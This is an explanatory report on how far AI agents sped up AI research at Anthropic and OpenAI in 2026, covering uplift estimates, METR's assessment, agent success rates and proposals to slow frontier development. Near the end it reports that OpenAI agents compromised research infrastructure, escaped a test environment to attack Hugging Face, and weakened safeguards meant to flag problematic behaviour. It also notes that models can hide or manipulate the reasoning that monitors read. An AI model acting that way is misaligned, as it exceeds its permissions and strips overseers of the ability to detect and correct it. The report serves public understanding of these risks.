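|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (the simple formula) | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

An eightfold rise in code implies nearly the same gain in research whether code is a poor or a good substitute for other work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers would stop coding once they had enough code and spend their time elsewhere. They would then produce eight times the code only if each hour of coding had become enormously more productive, which would free most of their former coding time for other work. If code is a good substitute, researchers would move nearly all their time into coding. A much smaller speedup per hour would then produce the same eightfold rise, but the extra code would be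 more useful to research.

The two effects cancel so closely only because eight is close to 7.39, the square of the constant e. If code output had risen fiftyfold, the elasticity would matter much more. But the cancellation doesn't depend much on b. With b at 0.3, the uplift is 1.78 for an elasticity of 0.5 and 1.86 for an elasticity of 2.

All of this assumes that researchers divide their time in the way that most advances research. If they do, the eightfold rise in code is evidence that the code is useful, since otherwise they would not have written so much of it. But if extra code is known to help little without more thinking, a sceptic can take the same rise as evidence that people are writing too much code. Kwa concedes that writing code with agents may simply be fun, and that convenience and company policy also affect what people do.

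### Wordier code and barely useful code

Agents may write more lines than people to do the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers completed tasks with and without AI, and their changes contained 1.22 to 2.57 times as many lines when they used AI. Kwa takes 1.83 as a rough central estimate, which would reduce Anthropic's eightfold rise to about 4.4. The simple formula then gives an uplift of 2.09.

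The timing of the rise suggests that wordiness explains only part of it. Code per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Claude already wrote most of the code at the start of that period, and Kwa has the impression that newer models are not much wordier than older ones. If that is right, wordiness cannot account for most of the increase from 2.5 to 8 times. But researchers who no longer have time to read their agents' code may not notice if it gets wordier.

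Agents also write code that works but contributes little. Kwa's examples from METR include a web page for watching long agent runs and a complete rewrite of a project's statistics for a single check. If AI speeds up such low-stakes code much more than important code, much of the eightfold rise consists of lines that matter less. Kwa modelled this by assuming that the speedup on important code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code, so a speedup of 8 on low-stakes code would go with a speedup of 2 on important code. Under this assumption, researcher uplift was between 2.33 and 2.66, and it fell to between 1.84 and 2.08 when Kwa also allowed for wordy code.

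Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5 for coding agents alone. That is above the range with both discounts, but the model leaves out AI's help with reading, planning and analysis. If AI made other work 1.3 times as productive, the undiscounted 2.83 would rise to 3.22.

Nate Rush, who worked on METR's trials, agrees that an uplift of 2 for a single researcher is plausible but objects to inferring so much from one metric. Rush points out that if the new code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, researchers produce only about 2.5 times as much real code, and the formula would then give an uplift of 1.58. Rush also questions whom the figure covers, since Anthropic counts everyone who contributed code in the previous twelve months and the company sells products as well as doing research. Kwa agrees that if the increase came mostly from people outside research, research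 would have sped up less.

Rush's numbers and several of Kwa's are guesses, and the two differ mainly in how large a discount they think likely. Anthropic could settle much of the disagreement by measuring how far reviewers can shorten Claude's code and human code without changing what it does. Until someone does, the eightfold rise is compatible with an uplift of about 1.5 to 3.

### From one researcher to the pace of progress

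AI companies also need computing power to test ideas. If researchers work faster but run the same number of experiments, progress speeds up by less than their work does. Kwa adopts a rough formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

pace = labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

With the same computing power, a researcher uplift of 2.83 speeds up progress by a factor of 1.77. The same calculation applies to the other estimates:

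| Assumption | Researcher uplift | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times as much real code (Rush's example) | 1.58 | 1.29 |
| Eight times the code, coding 30% of research time | 1.87 | 1.41 |
| Eight times the code, less the discount for wordiness | 2.09 | 1.50 |
| Kwa's central estimate | 2.5 | 1.66 |
| Eight times the code, no discount | 2.83 | 1.77 |
| Uplift needed to double the pace | 3.52 | 2 |

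In April 2026, Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, which covers the model's abilities and risks, described the company as "well short of" a sustained doubling of progress due to AI. Kwa thinks this is consistent with a researcher uplift above 2, because Anthropic was estimating the overall pace of progress. The figures for code output support this. Output in the first quarter was 5.8 times the old level, which implies an overall pace 1.62 times the old one with no discount and 1.37 times with the discount for wordiness. The second figure fits Anthropic's wording better. Anthropic has not published the method behind its estimate, so outsiders cannot check whether the agreement is a coincidence.

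Under this formula, a doubling would come late as a warning, because Kwa estimates that an uplift of 3.5 would basically require AI to do more than 90% of coding. Anthropic's computing power would also keep growing in the meantime. If it triples each year, as Kwa assumes, that alone raises the input to research by a factor of about 1.6 a year, but this increase doesn't count towards a threshold defined by AI's contribution.

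Cotra (2026), also on METR's staff, thinks the conversion is too generous in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A model's ability depends on both its algorithms and the computing power used to train it. Faster research improves only the algorithms, so they would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, labour has an exponent of 0.5, so the required uplift is two to three squared, or 4 to 9. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra suggests that sustaining a doubled pace for several months might take an uplift of about 10.

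By this reasoning, Kwa's uplift of 2.5 would have sped up the search for algorithms by a factor of 1.58, and overall progress by only about 1.3 to 1.4. Cotra's additional step seems right, since better research cannot increase the number of chips a company already has. The figure of 10 is much less certain, as Cotra says. Anthropic staff have informally reported an uplift close to 10, about 12, from the newest internal models, but self-reports have been too high before.

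### METR's assessment in October 2026

A more direct approach is to measure how fast the models improve. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment for this, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

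METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

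Other reasonable ways of doing METR's analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR says this drop may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent improvement, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Including unreleased models raises the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's own estimate had been about 1.7 before the newest internal models were added.

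METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration at the time of the assessment, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace had doubled, AI alone would account for a factor of about 1.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

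Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they relied on removed material. Much of that material had several plausible interpretations, so even a reader with full access might remain uncertain. The assessment is still better evidence than the count of lines of code, because it measures the models the research produced and was carried out by people outside the company.

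The difference between "almost two" and "two" matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the reason. In August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from numbers in that version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

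In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold. According to Cotra, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. With intervals this wide, no measurement can show the day a company crosses such a threshold, so a policy that takes effect only once the company is sure would take effect late.

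### Whether judgement stays human

Kwa's model assumes that only coding gets faster. That assumption would be cautious if AI also helped researchers decide what to try. Anthropic's report treats this judgement as the main thing people still do better than AI, and several tests now measure parts of it.

Models are already far ahead of people when someone else has set the goal and a program can score the result. Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same task, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible without failing any correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so the result does not mean that the company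 trains its real models 52 times as fast.

To test Claude's judgement, Anthropic looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as a training run that kept crashing. It picked 129 moments at which the researcher had taken a detour before the work got back on track. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that moment and proposed a next step. A separate Claude model, which knew how the session had ended, judged whether the proposal was better than what the researcher had done. It judged Opus 4.5's proposal better in 51% of comparisons and Mythos Preview's in 64%.

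The selection of moments favours Claude, since the researcher had gone wrong at all of them. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step was already strong, and the judge preferred the models' proposals only about 20% of the time. If both rates held generally, Claude would do better than researchers overall only if the researchers went wrong in more than about two-thirds of their decisions, which is hard to believe of a successful research team. The low rate also shows that the judge did not simply prefer anything a Claude model wrote. But nobody had tried the models' proposals, so one that the judge preferred could still have failed in practice.

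The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either number alone, because all the models were tested on the same moments. It suggests that judgement is improving along with coding, although a 13-point difference measured on 129 cases is not very precise.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests models by running the experiments they suggest, which avoids both the selected moments and the untested proposals. It defines research taste as the ability to choose interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, and its benchmark covers the last two. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that models cannot learn them in training, but they published a sample task that is not in the benchmark. In it, the researcher has to choose 500 million tokens (short pieces of text) from a pool ten times as large, so that a small model trained on them does well in nine languages.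 A model describes each experiment in words, and a separate coding agent writes the code and reports the results. Everyone gets the same coding agent, so that coding skill does not count as taste.

For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts used the same coding agent and had the same limit of 40 hours on one chip. At least two experts attempted each of the eight tasks, and only the best attempt at each counted. If that attempt needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model was twice as efficient.

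Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). It refused one of the eight tasks, but the result is almost the same on the other seven. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. From 2023 to December 2025, the efficiency of the best models doubled every 14 months. Since then, it has doubled about every three months.

The quality of the final results has improved more slowly. Models' scores relative to the experts, not adjusted for the computing they used, doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no sign of acceleration. Models have mostly become faster at reaching results that experts also reach. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the submitted solutions, and none contained a component new to the literature. None of the experts' solutions did either, so the tasks may not require invention.

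The models also had a clear score to aim at, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop could be due to chance, since there were so few tasks. The comparison also puts the model at a disadvantage, because the experts had the score when they worked. Models were also worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from a lucky run. The experts measured at the start how much results varied between identical runs, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check.

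Kwa's calculation leaves out the speedup that could come from better experiments. A researcher who needs half as many chip-hours for the same result has in effect doubled the available computing power. In Greenblatt's formula, a 2.3-fold efficiency gain would make progress about 1.45 times as fast, on top of any gain from faster coding. The effect would probably be smaller in a real laboratory, which runs many large experiments side by side, whereas TasteVal allowed one at a time on a single chip. But the estimate still weakens the argument that a shortage of computing power will hold back research however good the agents become.

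When Jaffe and Sherburn also put their trend into an existing forecasting model, the share of simulations in which improvements in taste alone made AI research accelerate indefinitely rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the ability to choose worthwhile problems improves as quickly as the abilities they measured, but neither TasteVal nor Anthropic's test of next steps measures that ability.

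Anthropic argues that the choice of problems may matter less than people think, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Even if Claude never learns to choose problems well, the company expects each researcher to steer far more work than before. This argument is plausible for the next few years of work on existing methods. It would fail if progress came to depend on the rare new ideas that appear years apart, and Anthropic acknowledges that today's training methods may not produce models that can come up with them.

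### How much of the work Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic began publishing a measure of how much of its own research AI had taken over. Claude led 26% of the work in August (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from less than 1% in February (IT之家, 2026, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*). More than 90% of the work was at least a collaboration between Claude and people, and Claude did none of it entirely on its own.

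Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and messages, grouped them into several hundred kinds, and had Claude investigate how staff did each kind. A separate Claude model then rated the degree of automation. Claude was therefore estimating its own contribution, and the tasks it leads may be less important than those led by people. The rise since February is too steep for a small bias to explain, unless the rating method changed. The rise also fits METR's finding, as summarized by Globaia, that the acceleration came mainly from AI assisting researchers, and that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself.

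Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also describes how the company oversees these agents. Most of the checking is automatic. IT之家 reports that one system examines actions before they run, and that in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion actions. Another system checks finished work and flags about 100,000 conversations a week for further checks. People review the roughly 50 it ranks as most urgent, or one in 2,000 of those flagged, so they are unlikely to see a serious case that the system ranks too low.

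## OpenAI's research agents and the pause of July 2026

OpenAI's researchers also hand much of their work to coding agents, and the company has published figures on how long the agents run, what they cost and how often they succeed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) appeared on 6 September, and a follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, appeared on 18 November. In October, agents finished nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks researchers gave them without needing any help. In July, agents had compromised OpenAI's own research infrastructure, and the company had stopped some of its training for about two weeks.

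### Agent-workdays and spending

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so a researcher who keeps four agents busy for six hours uses three. Before June, agents had run for fewer hours than people worked. The average reached 5.7 agent-workdays a day per researcher in October, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). More than two-thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at the busiest point of an average day.

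OpenAI counted the hours its agents ran, but Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described the result as "more than three days of research output" for every day that people work. The figure does not measure discoveries or productivity, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*. An agent that makes no progress for eight hours adds as much to the count as one that spends eight hours repairing an important fault. If a new model does the same job in half the time, the count falls even though the research has sped up.

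Spending on agents rose faster than running time. OpenAI gave figures for August and October, and the September figures below follow from the monthly increases in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026):

| Agent use per researcher per day | Mid-August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | over $600 | about $1,480 | $2,400 |
| 90th percentile | over $7,000 | about $11,200 | $23,000 |

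These are the prices an outside customer would pay. Mink notes in *OpenAI's research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* that they are not OpenAI's actual costs, and that "researchers" here includes people in supporting roles. Median spending roughly quadrupled while average running time less than doubled, so an hour of agent time probably became more expensive. OpenAI lists a switch to more expensive models as one possible reason, and it began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September.

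OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments. In August 2026, the number per active experimenter was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. But the company's computing power had grown a great deal over that period, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents.

Running more experiments doesn't necessarily speed up discovery. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a METR note from August, examined the record of improvements on seven public problems, such as training a small language model quickly. None showed a clear acceleration, although language models had contributed to two of the records. The note did find a change in pace in mathematics and in the discovery of security flaws. OpenAI doesn't publish most of its internal improvements, so its research may have sped up without these records showing it.

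### What agents finish without help

The success rates are closer to what a research manager would want to know. They rose for both lengths of task that OpenAI reported:

| Time a person would need | Finished unaided, March 2026 | Finished unaided, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents' success depended on the kind of work as well as its length. Between 1 August and 18 October, they succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. A stalled training run is usually easy to recognise, whereas serving code has to be both correct and fast, and some of its faults may appear only under heavy use.

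In *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half*, Udinmwen (2026) describes the other 75% as failures. That goes too far, because agents may have finished some of those tasks after a person stepped in. In the September data, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. The data don't show how many of these interventions the agent needed. If a researcher corrects an agent early to save time, the task counts as assisted even if the agent could have finished it alone.

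These rates look low next to METR's time horizon for GPT-6 Astra, which is about a working week. But METR's tasks come with complete instructions, and most have a result that a program can check. A researcher's request may depend on a conversation from last month or on how a particular team runs its experiments. OpenAI's figures also cover all the models its researchers used between March and October, including older and cheaper ones.

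### How OpenAI judged success

For the September report, OpenAI had an AI agent examine the records of each session and classify the outcome. The published success rates count only tasks whose outcome the agent could determine. If 100 tasks included 40 clear successes, 40 clear failures and 20 unclear outcomes, the published rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. Open-ended research is probably harder to classify than a repair with a passing test, so the rates may be weak evidence about the most exploratory work.

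OpenAI used an updated method to compare March and October. It also warned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, which can shift the success rate even if the agents stay the same. Suppose researchers delegate only monitoring tasks, of which agents always finish 79%, and serving tasks, of which they always finish 25%. If monitoring grows from 10% of the tasks in March to 40% in October, the overall success rate rises from 30% to 47%.

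That is about the same as the real figure for October, and monitoring was one of the uses that grew notably between January and August. But the change in delegation can also hide progress. OpenAI's staff report that they now give agents higher-level work, and if October's tasks were harder than March's tasks of the same length, the agents improved by more than the figures show. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would have to give the models from both months the same tasks. Still, the rates at least doubled for both lengths of task, which is hard to explain without better agents, given how quickly models improved on METR's fixed tasks over the same months.

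### What researchers complain about and what they still decide

In interviews for the November report, researchers criticised the agents' judgement about research and complained about "AI slop", or careless machine-made work. They said the GPT-6 Astra ideas discussed in the interviews had come from people. For the later GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex had helped produce key insights about pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. One researcher had "no confidence" of continuing to have better ideas than the agents.

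According to OpenAI, people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. The company sorted its agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because OpenAI measured the share in tokens, and a plan that sets a team's direction for a month can be much shorter than the code needed to carry it out.

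Agents have replaced some of the help that researchers used to get from colleagues. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours for people with broken experiments, but attendance fell during 2026, and one team ended its sessions. The number of posts in one of the main channels for technical questions also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where those questions went instead. With help from agents, researchers lose less time to broken tools, but the experts who used to answer their questions have fewer chances to notice that several teams share the same problem.

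OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep the best agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If 40% was the most they would give up, six people with agents were worth about as much to them as ten without, an uplift of about 1.67. The answer about computing power implies an uplift of about 1.34 under Greenblatt's formula, which the previous section used for Anthropic. Both numbers are well below Kwa's estimate of 2.5 for Anthropic's researchers. They come from hypothetical questions, and people may dislike giving up colleagues, but the answers don't support the idea that agents had tripled anyone's research.

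### The "automated research intern"

In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an automated research intern by September 2026, and in the September report it announced that it had reached the goal. It defines the intern as a system able to do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live (2026) objects that OpenAI itself set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and graded the result.

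Heaven (2026), in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, had already reported in March that the intern would handle tasks that take a person a few days, so OpenAI does not seem to have shortened the tasks at the last minute to meet its deadline. But the definition is too easy to meet, because it sets no success rate and "under human direction" does not limit how much help the system may get. An agent that completed one in ten three-day tasks, after repeated corrections, would arguably qualify.

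The published success rates also cover only tasks of up to eight hours, so they leave out the multi-day tasks in the definition. Given METR's horizon of about a working week, OpenAI's best model can plausibly complete some of them. If completing some is enough, the claim is probably true, but the word "intern" implies more reliability than the data support. A manager can usually give a good human intern a three-hour job and expect it to be finished. OpenAI's agents did that less than half the time in October, although a failed attempt by an agent tries the manager's patience less.

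The company's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Kahn describes this as a system that could choose its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision. It would need the judgement that OpenAI's researchers still find lacking in current models. A higher success rate on well-defined tasks would not show that a model has this judgement.

### An outside check on Codex

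Epoch AI looked for evidence that anyone can inspect, and used the public GitHub project where OpenAI develops much of Codex. It found 7,524 pull requests merged there between April 2025 and mid-June 2026. Three AI models estimated how long each one would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and Epoch AI used the middle estimate. It then spread those hours over the days when the pull request's authors had worked on it, and added up the daily totals for 41 core contributors.

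| Quarter | Days with merged work | At least 12 estimated hours | At least 24 estimated hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July to September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October to December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January to March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April to June 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

Each day counted in the last column contains more work than a person could do by hand, even without sleeping. Epoch AI's headline compares the 8.2% with 2.0% a year earlier, but the 2.0% represents only two days. The last quarter of 2025 is a better starting point. About six of 578 days reached this level then, compared with about 69 of 844 in spring 2026.

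The upward trend in the estimates is more reliable than their absolute level. For the typical pull request, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. If the middle estimate is twice the true figure, a day estimated at 24 hours of work contained only 12, which a determined engineer can manage without AI. That error would affect every quarter, so it would not cause the rise. Wordier code might cause it, if the models counted extra lines as extra work. Epoch AI treats its figures as an upper bound on the time saved, as METR did with its staff's transcripts.

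The study supports OpenAI's account that agents changed how much its engineers could produce in 2026, but it can't confirm the 3.1 agent-workdays or the success rates. Building a product like Codex is also different from inventing a better training method, and the data end just as agents were beginning to run for more hours than the research staff worked.

### The security failure and the pause

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI shut down the service that provides isolated environments for training, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Agents had also broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI restored the service with many more restrictions and paused reinforcement learning for about two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

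The pause did not cover all research. Between 20 July and 6 August, OpenAI used most of the computing it gave to Astra-class models (those in the same class as GPT-6 Astra) to test the new security measures. Some of the paused work then resumed under stronger controls, and some was still on hold when the September report appeared. OpenAI says it used to rely more on checks towards the end of training and now wants stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout.

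EconoTimes reports that the work OpenAI's staff did on safety and alignment, measured in weeks of contributions, rose by 77% between January and September, the largest absolute rise of any research area. OpenAI attributes the rise to new hires, staff who changed areas and the aftermath of the July failure, and calls the measure a proxy for where people directed their effort.

Problems continued under the tighter restrictions. On 20 October, OpenAI reported that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. One of the main ways companies catch such behaviour is by reading the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, but Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in a September essay that this is becoming less reliable. According to Kahn's account of the essay, advanced models can manipulate their written reasoning and can sometimes complete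 complex tasks without writing any. Codex's automatic reviewer relies on a separate monitor that reads this reasoning to catch a model that hides its intentions.

### Where the computing power went

The shutdown on 20 July affected everyone who used the service, and OpenAI's figures show that computing for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their work in the new environment. By contrast, the restriction OpenAI added on 7 August applied only to Astra, because of preliminary evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. Astra could then run only in research environments with higher security.

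In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. OpenAI published only percentages, but they are enough to work out the proportions:

| Computing for reinforcement learning (Astra-class use before the restriction = 100) | Before | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 100 | 41 |
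| Other models | about 293 | about 343 |
| Total | about 393 | about 384 |

Astra-class work fell from about a quarter of the total to about a tenth, but the total fell by only 2%. OpenAI says the pattern is consistent with researchers switching to other models, and staff described finding other uses for chips they could no longer use for Astra.

OpenAI's restriction was meant to keep a dangerous model in a safer place, not to reduce the use of computing power, so the fact that the chips stayed busy doesn't mean it failed. Progress probably slowed by more than 2%, since researchers had presumably been putting the chips to their most valuable use before the rule changed. But experiments on other models can produce methods that later improve the restricted one, so the loss was probably much smaller than 59.2%. One week of data from one company isn't enough to tell how much smaller, or how quickly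 Astra work recovered once teams had moved to the secure environments. The episode is still a warning for anyone who wants to slow AI research by restricting the most capable models, because much of the work may move to the next most capable model unless total computing power is also limited.

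## The 2026 proposals to pace automated AI research

By the summer of 2026, many of the people building the leading AI models wanted a way to slow the research their agents were speeding up. Employees asked the US government for help in July, OpenAI's chief scientist called for voluntary slowdowns in September, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law in November. Congress had passed no legislation on the issue by early December. The case for slowing down depends on several claims about coding agents, some much better supported than others.

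### From an open letter to a draft law

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories included chief executives and chief scientists, and Willison gives a later count of 1,324. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they did not ask anyone to change the pace yet. The letter is therefore good evidence that people inside the companies want a way to slow automated AI development, but not that they agree on when to use it.

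They went to the government because no company wants to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma from game theory. Two companies may both prefer a slow race to a fast one, but if each gains by speeding up no matter what the other does, both will speed up. Clark's *Import AI 468* (2026) describes an analysis by MIT and Columbia researchers, which found that rivals can agree to slow down if they have enough trust and transparency. Clark co-founded Anthropic and signed the letter.

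*An Alien Mind*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), describes the same pressure from inside an AI company. OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because Pachocki sees no other way to stay at the frontier, but he does not think greatly accelerating this research is necessarily right for the whole field. He believes no company has solved alignment (getting AI to try to do the right thing by human standards) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hopes companies will slow down voluntarily until there are mandatory safety standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

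On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. On 29 September, companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

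Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law with five parts. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises them and notes that they would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

| Part of the law | What it would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessments | An assessment whenever a frontier model enters training or internal use, and disclosure of serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, with power to block a release or internal training |
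| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with access like an employee's, on the model of bank supervisors |
| A speed limit | A wait before a significantly more capable model helps to improve the next one |
| Pacing the frontier | No training or deployment past set levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security |

The wait would last 60 to 90 days, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic has begun with a 14-day wait for its own models, which could grow over time. The company has also delayed pretraining its next model from November until at least January and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. Amodei calls these steps experiments, so Anthropic has not promised to continue them.

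On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different kind of limit in *People must remain in control of the future*. They would limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people and require companies to prove their safeguards before each increase in capability. Altman and Brockman also consider it imperative to keep building smarter AI, so they disagree with Amodei less than their different wording implies.

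### How much time a waiting period buys

A 75-day wait would delay research by less than 75 days, because the company could keep using its older model. If the new model would make research g times as fast as the old one does, a wait of W days costs

delay = W × (1 − 1/g)

Suppose g is 1.5. Researchers using the old model would take 75 days to do what they could have done in 50 with the new one, so the company would lose 25 days. With Anthropic's 14-day wait, it would lose less than five. If g were 5, the company would lose 60 days during the 75-day wait. The limit therefore has the most effect when each new model speeds up research a great deal, which is the situation Amodei fears.

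In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He had earlier compared the race to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, and he now thinks Amodei is offering to slow down to 85 when the driver needs to stop. For the sake of argument, he assumes that only six more generations of Claude separate the take-off of recursive self-improvement from a critical level of ability. Six waits of 14 days would then delay that level by at most 12 weeks, and by about four weeks if g is 1.5. Six waits of 75 days would delay it by at most 15 months, and by five months if g is 1.5.

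Amodei wrote in September that spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. By this calculation, the proposed wait is unlikely to provide that much time without the law's other four parts. The power to block training could cause a much longer delay, but its effect would depend on the capability levels lawmakers choose, which the outline does not specify.

The wait also exempts safety and security work, for which Anthropic's staff may use a new model immediately. This exemption would be hard to police because the same work often makes models more capable. Pachocki cites reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings guide a model's training, as an example of progress in alignment, but the method was also key to the first commercial AI assistants.

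### Objections from both sides

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules to suit itself. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that testing and auditing are fixed costs, which a large company with one family of models can absorb but the makers of many small custom models cannot.

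The law would cover only companies at or near the frontier, so most makers of custom models would not bear its costs. The objection is stronger for a start-up about to reach the frontier, which would take on those costs just as it began to compete with Anthropic. Narrow coverage might also miss some smaller models that people can download and strip of their safeguards.

Amodei's positions on state law and lawsuits also fit poorly with the charge of regulatory capture, because a company trying to protect itself would usually want limits on state regulation and protection from lawsuits when it has complied with the law. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that a federal law should override state laws on the particular safety functions the federal law covered. According to passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei now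 wants states to be free to go further in most areas, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they have complied with the law.

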